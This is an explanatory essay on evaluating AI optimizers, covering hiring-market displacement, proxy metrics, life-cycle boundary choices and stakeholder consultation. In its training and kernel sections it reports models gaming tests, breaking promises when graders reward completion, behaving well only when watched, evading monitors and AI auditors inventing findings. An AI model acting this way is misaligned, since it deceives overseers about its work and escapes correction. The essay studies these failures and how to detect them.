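| Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took less time scored higher | Measured |
| The ablest fifth of workers get hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often | Simulated |
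| Average wages fall by 5%, and 1.5% fewer job posts lead to a hire | Simulated |

The fall from $25.67 to $14.85 understates the change, because scores also became more spread out. Galdin and Silbert estimate that one extra point on their 18-point scale was worth about $9 before AI arrived and about $3 after. Nobody randomized AI's arrival, so other market changes may have contributed to the drop.

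The simulation uses a model fitted to data from before language models and assumes that employers can learn nothing from written applications, although in reality they still placed some value on better ones. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making coders more productive. The 19% and 14% are therefore best read as estimates of what would happen if applications gave employers no information and nothing else changed.

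A good coder who writes every proposal by hand can still lose work, because employers have less reason to trust a careful proposal. In the model, the site's other information about workers, such as their ratings, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. More capable workers also tend to need higher pay, so they do worse when employers choose mainly on price. The total gain to workers and employers falls by only 1%, and employers are slightly better off, so an assessor who looked only at the total would miss most of the effect on the most capable workers.

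Experiments support parts of this explanation. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring them more interviews. Recruiters placed more value on good letters written by people when they learned that applicants were using AI. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less skilled ones. But *Labor market signals* also relies on a model to estimate the harm to the wider market.

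### When no such experiment is possible

An assessor often arrives after everyone has access to the tool, or works for a firm that can't assign it to whole towns. The assessor may still be able to bound the net effect. Suppose all we know about the 200 applicants is that 60 of the 100 users and 40 of the 100 non-users got jobs. If the success rate without any AI would have been *b*, the tool added 100 − 200*b* jobs. If users took no jobs from non-users, *b* is 40% and the tool added 20 jobs. If every extra job users got would otherwise have gone to a non-user, *b* is 50% and the tool added none. The net effect is therefore between 0 and 20 jobs, provided the tool neither reduced hiring nor helped non-users. Knowing how many posts employers normally fill can narrow this range a lot. If they normally fill at least 95 of the 100 posts, the tool added at most five jobs.

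It also helps to calculate how small a loss per non-user would cancel the users' gain. If 1,000 users each become 4 percentage points more likely to get a job, and they compete with 100,000 other people, an average loss of 0.04 percentage points per competitor is enough. Hardly any study could detect a loss that small, so finding no harm to non-users would not rule out a loss that cancels the gain. The assessor would do better to ask employers whether the tool led them to create or fill more posts. Where researchers have already varied the share of users between markets, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides a way to test whether the effect on every non-user stays below a chosen limit. Passing the test doesn't prove that every effect is below the limit, especially in a small study.

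Researchers can also compare non-users with similar people in places the tool hasn't reached. Crépon and colleagues describe two earlier studies of job-search programmes that did this. A British study found no significant effect on ineligible people living in areas with the programme. A Danish study found signs of substantial harm to the control group when it compared that group with job seekers in counties outside the trial. Researchers didn't choose the areas at random in either study, so differences between local economies could have hidden a loss or made one appear where there was none. Checking that the areas followed similar trends beforehand makes this less likely.

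A firm that can randomize only its own customers can check whether sales moved from one of its products to another. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, found no significant change in what customers bought elsewhere on the platform, which makes it less likely that the AI only moved sales between categories. But the AI may have led customers to buy things earlier, and the study does not show what would happen if competing platforms adopted similar tools.

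A market total can show displacement that a firm's own records miss, if it covers the whole market. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, that Amazon sold between 2023 and 2026. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Part of that fall is probably due to the sample containing only books published since January 2023, which meant that older books, which usually sell less, made up a growing share of it.

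Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days of sales. Revenue per selling title with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 books and the 2025 books. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived latest and was least common. This pattern fits displacement, but readers' tastes may have changed, and revenue per book also falls when more people write books without AI. A better total would be readers' spending on all novels, old and new. If that total stayed level while sales of AI-written books rose, sales of other books fell.

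## Expect a strong optimizer to neglect what is not scored

Leaving water out of a study of a cooling plant doesn't change how much water the plant uses, but leaving it out of the score that an AI controller works to improve may increase that use. The controller tries many settings and keeps those that cut the electricity bill, including any that do so by evaporating more water. The boundary therefore affects the optimizer's incentives, because harm outside it doesn't lower the score.

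A score like this is a proxy metric, a measurement that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. Any new tool can shift a burden by accident, but a search for higher scores favours settings that shift burdens onto whatever the score omits. A bus-charging scheduler scored only on the depot's electricity bill would do best by charging no buses. The depot would notice the uncharged buses the next morning, but it might take years to notice that a scheduler was lowering the bill in ways that wore out the batteries.

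### Ten units of effort

Suppose a team divides ten units of effort between two goods, *a* and *b*, and only *a* is scored. The score is √*a* and the true value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of effort on either good adds less value than the one before.

| Effort on *a* | Effort on *b* | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
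| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from an equal split to all effort on *a* raises the score by 41% and cuts the true value by 29%. Most of the loss comes at the end. The first unit moved lowers the true value by 0.02 and the last lowers it by 0.84, although each raises the score by about 0.2.

A team that started with one unit on *a* would gain from optimizing the score until the split was equal, and would be worse off than at the start only once it had more than nine units on *a*. A short trial could therefore correctly show that the optimizer helped, while the same optimizer with the same score could do harm a year later.

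### The incomplete-metric theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is general under four main assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one.
- The attributes share limited resources, so raising one uses some up and lowering one frees some.
- The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it counts.
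- The optimizer keeps going until the proxy reaches, or gets as close as possible to, its highest feasible value.

If the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and get a better score.

The main theorem is stronger. Optimization will eventually push utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an uncounted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

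The set of feasible states that people would find acceptable is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimizer can still take a little more from an uncounted attribute and raise the score again. The best scores therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an optimizer that gets close enough to them has to leave it. This happens even if the proxy is perfectly accurate about everything it counts, as long as the attributes share resources and the proxy omits at least one of them.

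In the ten-unit example, *b* can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. Some real quantities can get much worse before they reach a limit. For example, a maintenance planner can let postponed repairs pile up for a long time before its score reflects them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When each is 5, utility is 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement quality, a system that fully optimizes them raises each to 7.07 and cuts the other two to 0, so utility falls to 14.1. Whichever two attributes the designers score, optimization eventually lowers utility. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how much harm real recommenders do.

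### Workers with several tasks

Economists met the same problem in designing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that a bonus for one task draws a worker's attention away from the others.

Suppose a worker gives ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided. The employer asks for five on *a* and five on *b*, and gets a value of 4.47. If the employer then adds a bonus for *a*, however small, all ten hours go to *a* and the value drops to 3.16. A larger bonus might persuade the worker to put in more hours, but restoring the original value would take 20 hours on *a* alone. Measuring *a* more accurately wouldn't help, because the loss comes from neglecting *b*.

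Employees may also look after *b* out of pride or habit, which reduces the harm from a badly designed bonus. An AI optimizer may have no such motive. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is leaving the task unoptimized, which can be the right choice when *b* matters a great deal and nobody can measure it.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that lowering *b* always frees resources for *a*, which is false when *b* helps to produce *a*. A delivery firm that scores its route planner on parcels delivered may find that drivers need rest to deliver them. Suppose the score is *a*<sup>0.8</sup>*b*<sup>0.2</sup>. The optimizer then puts eight units into *a* and two into *b*, and the true value is 4.24, 5% below its maximum. The drivers get the amount of rest that maximizes deliveries, which may be less than they need to stay healthy.

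Economists call goods that work together complements. If *b* helps to produce the score, the optimizer has a reason to protect it. But if *b* doesn't affect the score and people need both goods together, neglecting *b* does more damage. If the true value is the smaller of *a* and *b*, as with left and right shoes, an equal split of effort is worth 5 and putting all effort into *a* is worth nothing.

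Stopping early also helps. If the team in the table starts from an equal split and stops at seven units on *a*, it gets 44% of the available rise in score with 7% of the possible loss in value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting optimization power in this way. But the team can't tell from the score where to stop, and the limit may stop working after an upgrade. A metric that was harmless with last year's model can become harmful when a stronger model finds settings that the old one missed.

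People can also revise the metric as effects appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising, up to a point, if people repeatedly score the attributes that currently give them the most utility per unit of shared resources. In the ten-unit example, that means scoring *a* only while it gets less effort than *b*. The proof assumes that the optimizer lowers unscored attributes only to raise scored ones, and that it changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the metric. Without the first assumption, the best choice in the worst case is to switch the optimizer off immediately. People also have to see the effects in time. If a loss of skill takes three years to show, they can't revise the metric in response to it during the first year.

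### What happens to models during training

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

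| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations that used mostly harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible.

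The experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run. It is weaker evidence about the models people use today, because o3 is an old model and released models receive safety training. The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, which did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been shorter or less varied, but one failed replication can't establish the reason.

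Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig its tests but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. It behaves well as long as it expects someone to check.

Two lines of theory help to explain why unscored traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when a trait's definition stays fixed, a training step changes its average level by

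Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers flatter the user, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If a step makes right answers 20% more likely and wrong ones 20% less likely, flattery rises from 60% to 64% of answers, although the grader never scored it. In experiments on a small language model, the formula closely tracked how far a user's wrong hints swayed its answers. Unscored qualities can therefore grow or shrink without competing for any shared resource.

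The other line of work concerns variety in training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one of 100 training environments is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. If the prediction holds for large models, developers can't rely on adding more kinds of task to get rid of reward-seeking.

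### A speedup that came from the test

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels for AI chips. Sakana reported a median speedup of 1.52x on the 186 of 250 tasks the system improved, and speedups of 50x or more on a few. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's headline claim of kernels "as high as 10—100x faster" than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

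Outsiders could not reproduce the large gains. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the test that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. In those cases correctness was outside the boundary, though people had assumed it was inside, because the system was scored on whatever the test accepted.

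A large search is likely to select a program that exploits a flaw, even if such programs are rare. Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 exploits a flaw and shows a fake 50-fold speedup, while no genuine speedup is more than threefold. A system that tries ten candidates and keeps the fastest has a 1% chance of keeping a fake. With 5,000 candidates, the chance is over 99%, so the most impressive results need the most checking.

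The problem extends beyond one company. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found programs that passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used test for such code, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In response to such cases, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* introduced sturdier tests and a guideline for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible. For example, a program can't finish faster than the chip can read the data it needs. The problem persists in stronger models. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes frontier models exploiting the tests on realistic code-optimization tasks, and *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own documents report reward hacking in recent models.

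### Remedies and their costs

The obvious response is to add metrics. Suppose there are three goods, the true value is the sum of their square roots, and the team again has ten units of effort. An equal split is worth 5.48. Scoring only one good yields a value of 3.16 and scoring two yields 4.47, so the second metric recovers more than half of the loss. The weights don't have to be exact. With two goods, an optimizer that counts *a* three times as heavily as *b* puts nine units into *a* and one into *b*, for a value of 4.00. An equal split would be worth 4.47, and leaving *b* out would be worth only 3.16. So a crude measure of something important is often worth including, although the firm has to pay for the measurement and settle the weights.

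Adding metrics can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward both the goal and a step towards it. In its main example, even a small reward for the step keeps the optimizer there indefinitely, because reaching the goal brings one large reward followed by a very long wait. A coding agent that earns points for every test it writes might keep writing tests and never finish the program. The theorem also still applies as long as any attribute is left unscored.

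A firm can instead keep some measures out of the optimizer's objective and use them only to judge the result. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for AI systems that repeatedly rewrite code, judging the code on more realistic tasks that the systems can't see. If the score rises while the hidden measure stays flat or falls, the gain is probably false. The drawback is that the optimizer can't learn from the hidden measure, even where that would have improved its work. The protection also weakens if a team keeps retraining until a version passes, because the team is then optimizing against the hidden measure too, so it needs new tests from time to time.

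Penalties for side effects act earlier, during the optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer could hold every unscored attribute constant, a suitable proxy would rise only when utility did. That rule would also block good trades. The team with one unit on *a* and nine on *b* would be stuck at 4.00, because it could reach 4.47 only by taking effort from *b*. Protecting attributes that nobody has listed is the harder problem.

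Penalties can reduce performance as well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies language drift, the strange wording that can appear in models' written reasoning when training scores only the final answer. Koller proves that reinforcement learning allows this drift to grow without limit, and that developers can't constrain it without also constraining the expected reward. Developers who want to read a model's reasoning may therefore have to accept lower scores.

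A penalty also works only on what somebody detects. Hu and colleagues warn that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They tested an alternative that confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This could prevent even some cheating the monitors couldn't detect, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

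A periodic audit can look for harm that nobody thought to penalize. The auditor measures a few unscored quantities, preferably without announcing which, and compares them with their levels before the optimizer was deployed. Audits take skilled people's time, and a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it expects an audit. Using AI auditors reduces the human work but creates another proxy. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded AI auditors for alarming findings or for identifying hidden behaviour, and the auditors learned to make up findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but to keep false alarms rare, the auditors also needed practice on models with no planted behaviour.

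How often to audit depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose neglect costs a firm $100 in the first month, $200 in the second and so on until an audit finds and fixes it, and each audit costs $600. Audits and neglect together would cost the firm $700 a month if it audited either monthly or yearly. Auditing every three or four months would bring this down to $400. If a stronger optimizer made the harm grow four times as fast, the best interval would be two months, and the total would rise to $900 a month.

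## Decide where to stop and who decides

Every widening of a system boundary costs time and money. Stopping early also has a cost, and life-cycle assessors have tried to measure it.

Truncation error comes from leaving out processes beyond the system boundary. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that it can be about 50% in conventional studies, which trace a product's inputs back from supplier to supplier. Tracing more inputs doesn't always solve this. *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, also by Lenzen, reports that about 100 direct suppliers were enough for a reasonably complete figure for the energy behind electricity generation in Australia. For the other industries examined in detail, even 10,000 inputs from the next stage back captured less than 80% of the energy. Suh and colleagues add that the processes an assessor leaves out can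 contribute as much as those counted, and that an assessor can't call a process negligible without assessing it.

Cutting off two products at the same stage doesn't make the comparison fair either, because it may capture a different share of each product's emissions. Lenzen's example is a plastic bottle and a glass one. Suppose a study finds 8 kg of CO2 for the plastic bottles and 6 kg for the glass, but captures 80% of the plastic total and only 50% of the glass total. The full figures are 10 kg for plastic and 12 kg for glass, so the study's ranking is wrong.

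### How fast the layers fade

A supply chain can be written as a series of layers:

total emissions = *f*(*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …)*y*

Here *y* lists what somebody buys, *f* lists the emissions from making one unit of each product, and *A* is a table of the direct inputs each product needs. *I* leaves *y* as it is, so the first term covers making the purchased products themselves. Multiplying *y* by *A* once gives the direct inputs, multiplying by *A* again gives the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

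Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, invented an economy small enough to work through by hand. It produces only corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn. Making 1 kg of popcorn takes 0.5 kg of corn, 0.7 megajoules of energy and 0.03 of a machine. The table shows the layers calculated from their figures.

| Layer | What it covers | CO2 | Running share of the total |
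|---|---|---|---|
| *fy* | Making the popcorn | 1.00 kg | 28% |
| *fAy* | Making the corn, energy and machines it needs | 2.14 kg | 88% |
| *fA*²*y* | Making the inputs to those | 0.36 kg | 99% |
| All later terms | Everything further back | 0.05 kg | 100% |

The largest eigenvalue of *A* determines how fast the layers shrink. An eigenvector of *A* is a mix of products whose inputs form the same mix, scaled by a number called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 0.7, making one unit of the mix takes 0.7 units of the same mix, making those takes 0.49 units, and so on. In general, a purchase is a combination of such mixes. After a few layers, the mixes with smaller eigenvalues have almost vanished, so each layer is about *λ* times the one before, where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue. The uncounted layers then total about *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times the last one counted.

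In the popcorn economy *λ* is 0.12, so the uncounted layers total only about 14% of the last layer counted. Real economies are much more connected. Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, list values of 0.71 for the United States, 0.67 for China and 0.39 for Rwanda. At 0.71, an assessor who stops after any late layer omits nearly two and a half times that layer's amount.

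### When filling a gap makes the answer worse

Hybrid LCA fills the gaps with input-output tables, in which national statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The tables cover the whole economy, but they group products into dozens or hundreds of sectors. Treating the different products in a sector as alike causes aggregation error.

Yang and colleagues used their popcorn economy to show that filling a gap in the data with a sector average can cause a larger error than leaving the gap. They removed corn from the data, then replaced it with an average for "agriculture", a sector that merged corn with wheat.

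| Data used | CO2 for 1 kg of popcorn | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.55 kg | |
| Corn left out | 2.36 kg | 33.7% |
| Corn replaced by the average for agriculture | 5.87 kg | 65.3% |

The average did badly because wheat farming emits 5 kg of CO2 per dollar of output and corn farming emits only 1 kg. When Yang and colleagues made wheat emit as much per kilogram as corn, filling the gap with the average worked better than leaving it empty. They expect sector averages to work well for a missing input such as electricity, which usually has its own sector, but to be much riskier for a single vegetable.

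Pomponi and Lenzen replied that such a loosely connected economy makes truncation look harmless. In their version, growing crops and making machines take twice as much energy, corn farming needs 25 times as much machinery, and the energy system runs largely on corn. This raised *λ* to 0.67. Leaving out the third and later layers then missed about 41% of emissions, compared with under 1% in the original economy with corn and wheat merged.

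They also repeated the test of removing corn, and reported a truncation error of 70.8% and an aggregation error of 70.0%. These are nearly equal, and it is doubtful which is larger. The totals in their accepted manuscript are 8.78 kg with complete data, 2.35 kg without corn and 15.93 kg with the merged sector. Those totals give errors of about 73% and 81%, which would make the sector average the worse choice.

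Two other results support Pomponi and Lenzen's case better. Yang and colleagues' economy is far less connected than any real economy on Pomponi and Lenzen's list, so it understates truncation. It also merges two unusually different crops. When Pomponi and Lenzen changed the crops' emissions per dollar from 1 and 5 kg to 2 and 4 kg, the aggregation error in that economy fell from 64.3% to 25.1%. But Pomponi and Lenzen's own economy is also invented. It matches the connectedness of real countries but not their technology, since no large country gets most of its energy from corn.

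Lenzen's work on Australian data gives another reason to fill gaps. Most entries in the input-output tables were uncertain by 20–80%, but the energy totals calculated from them were uncertain by only about 10–20%, because random errors partly cancel when added together. Truncation errors can't cancel this way, because every omitted emission makes the total too low.

*Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA* tried the method on an existing study. Filling the study's gaps raised the average estimate of greenhouse gas emissions by 38% and left the relative spread of the results at only 3–4%. Better supplier data for just ten items then narrowed the spread substantially. But a narrow spread doesn't prove that the new total is right, because nobody knew the true total. In the popcorn economy, repeated calculations with the wrong average would also agree closely.

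Yang and Heijungs (2019), in *Moving from completing system boundaries to more realistic modeling of the economy*, argue that unrealistic modeling is a bigger problem than incomplete boundaries. A supply-chain model, with or without input-output tables, assumes that every supplier grows in proportion to demand, and it leaves out prices and shortages. Their example is corn ethanol in the United States. A complete model would include the makers of stuffed animals in China, though there is no evidence that ethanol has affected them, and it could still leave out land clearing driven by grain prices. Yang and Heijungs would fit the boundary to the decision and widen it for a change large enough to move markets. Schaubroeck (2019), in *Both completing system boundaries and realistic modeling of the economy*, replies that researchers can pursue both aims. The field as a whole can, but a single assessor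 with a month to do the work has to choose, and Yang and Heijungs give better advice for that situation.

### An analogy with work that creates more work

Nobody has a table like *A* for the ways an AI optimizer affects skills, trust or other people's time, so these results carry over to AI evaluation only by analogy. The analogy is closest where one task leads to another. If a coding assistant saves 2 hours of writing on each change but causes 1 hour of fixes, and each hour of fixes causes *λ* hours of further fixes, then the fixes for each change take 1/(1 − *λ*) hours in all.

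| Further fixes per hour of fixes (*λ*) | Net saving, counting only the first round | Net saving, counting every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 hour | 0.9 hours |
| 0.50 | 1 hour | 0 hours |
| 0.67 | 1 hour | −1 hour |

A study that stopped after one round would give the same answer in all three cases. An assessor should therefore follow the effects further when many things depend on the optimizer's output. For example, an assessor should track the effects of code in a shared library for longer than those of a script that one person runs once.

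Coarse averages are also risky here. Suppose the assistant saves a team 40 hours a month, and checking its work takes 6. An assessor who never measured the checking time might borrow an industry average of 50 hours from a survey that mixed small web teams with makers of medical devices. Using that average would turn a gain of 34 hours into an apparent loss of 10, whereas leaving out checking time would overstate the gain but still correctly show that the assistant helped.

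The analogy doesn't extend to the direction of the error. Omitted emissions always make a product look cleaner than it is, but an evaluation of AI can omit benefits as easily as drawbacks.

### Stop when nothing plausible could change the decision

An assessor who wants to support a decision doesn't need a complete total. It is enough to widen the boundary until no plausible omitted item could reverse the decision. In practice:

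1. Calculate the margin, which is how far the optimizer is ahead of the baseline or behind it.
2. List the omitted items that would count against the current answer, and give each the largest size that seems plausible.
3. If together they come to less than the margin, stop. If not, measure the item that promises to settle the matter most cheaply, then start again.

The list contains only costs when the optimizer is ahead, because further benefits couldn't reverse the answer, and only benefits when it is behind.

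The alternative is a fixed cut-off, such as the 1% typical of life-cycle assessment. The bus depot example shows that this can require too much data or too little. Running the AI scheduler costs $471 a night, so a 1% cut-off excludes items below $4.71. Compared with plugging the buses in on return, the scheduler saves $549 a night, so a $5 item couldn't matter, but the cut-off would still require data on it. Compared with a timer, the scheduler saves only $9 a night. Two items of $4.70 each would wipe that out, but the cut-off excludes both.

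A fixed cut-off is also circular, because the assessor can't know what 1% of the total is until somebody has estimated the total. In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) found that tightening the cut-off only slightly reduced truncation error. They recommend using input-output data to locate the large omissions.

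A coarse average is useful for setting a limit, because the limit can be rough as long as it isn't too low. The average itself would be too low for some products. When Lenzen merged up to 100 randomly chosen product groups, individual figures were mostly within 100% of the average, so double the average is a fair first limit for most products. It would still be too low for the few that use far more than the rest, as crops do with water.

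The advantage of fixed cut-offs is that an auditor can check whether somebody followed them. The stopping rule, by contrast, depends on what the assessor finds plausible, so a vendor could dismiss every inconvenient item. The assessor should therefore write down the limits, with reasons, before calculating the margin, and should ask somebody who stands to lose from the optimizer to add to the list.

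Sometimes the omitted items exceed the margin and measuring them costs more than the answer is worth. The scheduler's advantage over a timer is $9 a night, or about $3,300 a year, so a $10,000 study of battery wear makes no sense for one depot. The manager could buy the timer, or rent the scheduler by the month and monitor battery wear.

### Report a verdict that flips

The verdict on an AI optimizer can switch between "helped" and "hurt" more than once as the boundary widens. In the table's example, a company replaces some of its telephone staff with an AI support agent. The items are invented and added one at a time.

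| What is counted | Net effect per month |
|---|---|
| $30,000 of wages saved, less an $8,000 fee | +$22,000 |
| Plus $6,000 of extra work for the complaints team | +$16,000 |
| Plus 2,000 hours of customers' time, at $15 an hour | −$14,000 |
| Plus 500 night-time callers who no longer wait until morning, at $40 each | +$6,000 |

Anyone could stop at the row they liked best, so the report should show every row and the value at which the answer changes. For example, it might say: "The agent saves the company $16,000 a month. It helps the company and its customers combined if an hour of customers' time is worth less than $18, assuming each night-time caller gains $40." If each of those callers gained only $20, the $18 limit would fall to $13 and the final row would become a loss of $4,000.

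More data could settle how many hours customers lose, but readers could still disagree about whether the company ought to count those hours at all.

### Who is responsible, and who gets a say

*Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues, 2018) links the choice of boundary to three views of social responsibility. Under value chain or supply chain responsibility, a firm answers for the activities in its product's chain, including some it can't influence. Under consequential responsibility, it answers for what its own decisions change.

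These views lead to different lists for the support agent. A company that accepts responsibility for its supply chain would count emissions from the factory that made the AI chips, even if its subscription didn't change the factory's output. One that accepts consequential responsibility would count the customers' lost hours, even though customers aren't part of its supply chain.

Weidema and colleagues say no system model is right or wrong in general, because each view of responsibility has its own matching model. But they think it is inconsistent for a firm to count the consequences of other people's actions in its chain while ignoring the consequences of its own. They conclude that a responsible firm must always count what its decisions change, and may also count the rest of the chain. This conclusion is persuasive, and it allows for people who don't want to profit from a supplier's misconduct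 even when a boycott would achieve nothing. It doesn't settle how much weight to give each person's losses, or who should decide that.

The systems theorist Werner Ulrich has worked on this problem since the 1980s. Ulrich (2022) points out that any boundary is partial in two senses. It covers only part of what people could consider, and it serves some people better than others. His method, boundary critique, uses twelve questions to identify both kinds of partiality. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. *Critical Systems Heuristics* includes three questions about people whom a system harms without involving them: who represents their interests, what chance they have to express those interests and free themselves from the system's worldview, and what room there is for reconciling different worldviews.

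In the support agent's case, there may currently be nobody who represents customers who give up. When they hang up, the software records the call as resolved. A deaf customer might point out that the company closed its text service when it introduced the agent, an effect no manager had thought to list. This matters for the stopping rule because an effect that seems implausible to the assessor may be obvious to the person who experiences it.

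Ulrich therefore treats boundary critique as something people do together, rather than a task for experts. The naturalsciences.ch guide *Emancipatory boundary critique* calls for at least one expert and one non-expert. It also gives plain versions of the questions because Ulrich's terms, such as "witness" and "guarantor", can be hard to follow.

Consultation has limits. Future customers can't attend, the people who do attend may not be typical, and people who have heard one another out may still disagree. Consultation also takes time, so a depot choosing between a timer and a $15-a-night scheduler might only talk to the drivers and the night supervisor. A hospital or a benefits office should do much more, because patients and claimants have more to lose and often can't go elsewhere. Someone still has to set the weights afterward. That should be someone the affected people can hold to account,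 not the assessor, whose technical skill gives them no special authority to decide whose time matters.

### When people disagree about the goal

Mathematicians are having a similar argument about what their field is for. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that earlier that week OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

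The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to announce solutions leave no time for this work, and that too many true-or-false results could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

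More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but some prominent mathematicians declined. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis, and that people learn a great deal from working on a problem even if they fail. But Gowers, also a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers doesn't want to tell a large fraction of the profession that its temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist who didn't sign either, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). AI clearly threatens that pleasure, and Tsimerman also worries about the field's future.

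Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (one of the companies the medallists criticise), goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. To the extent that mathematics is valuable for discovering what is true, whether or not people understand it, Nguyen thinks mathematicians should welcome machines that find and confirm truths. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always finishes benefits from a correct proof that nobody has read.

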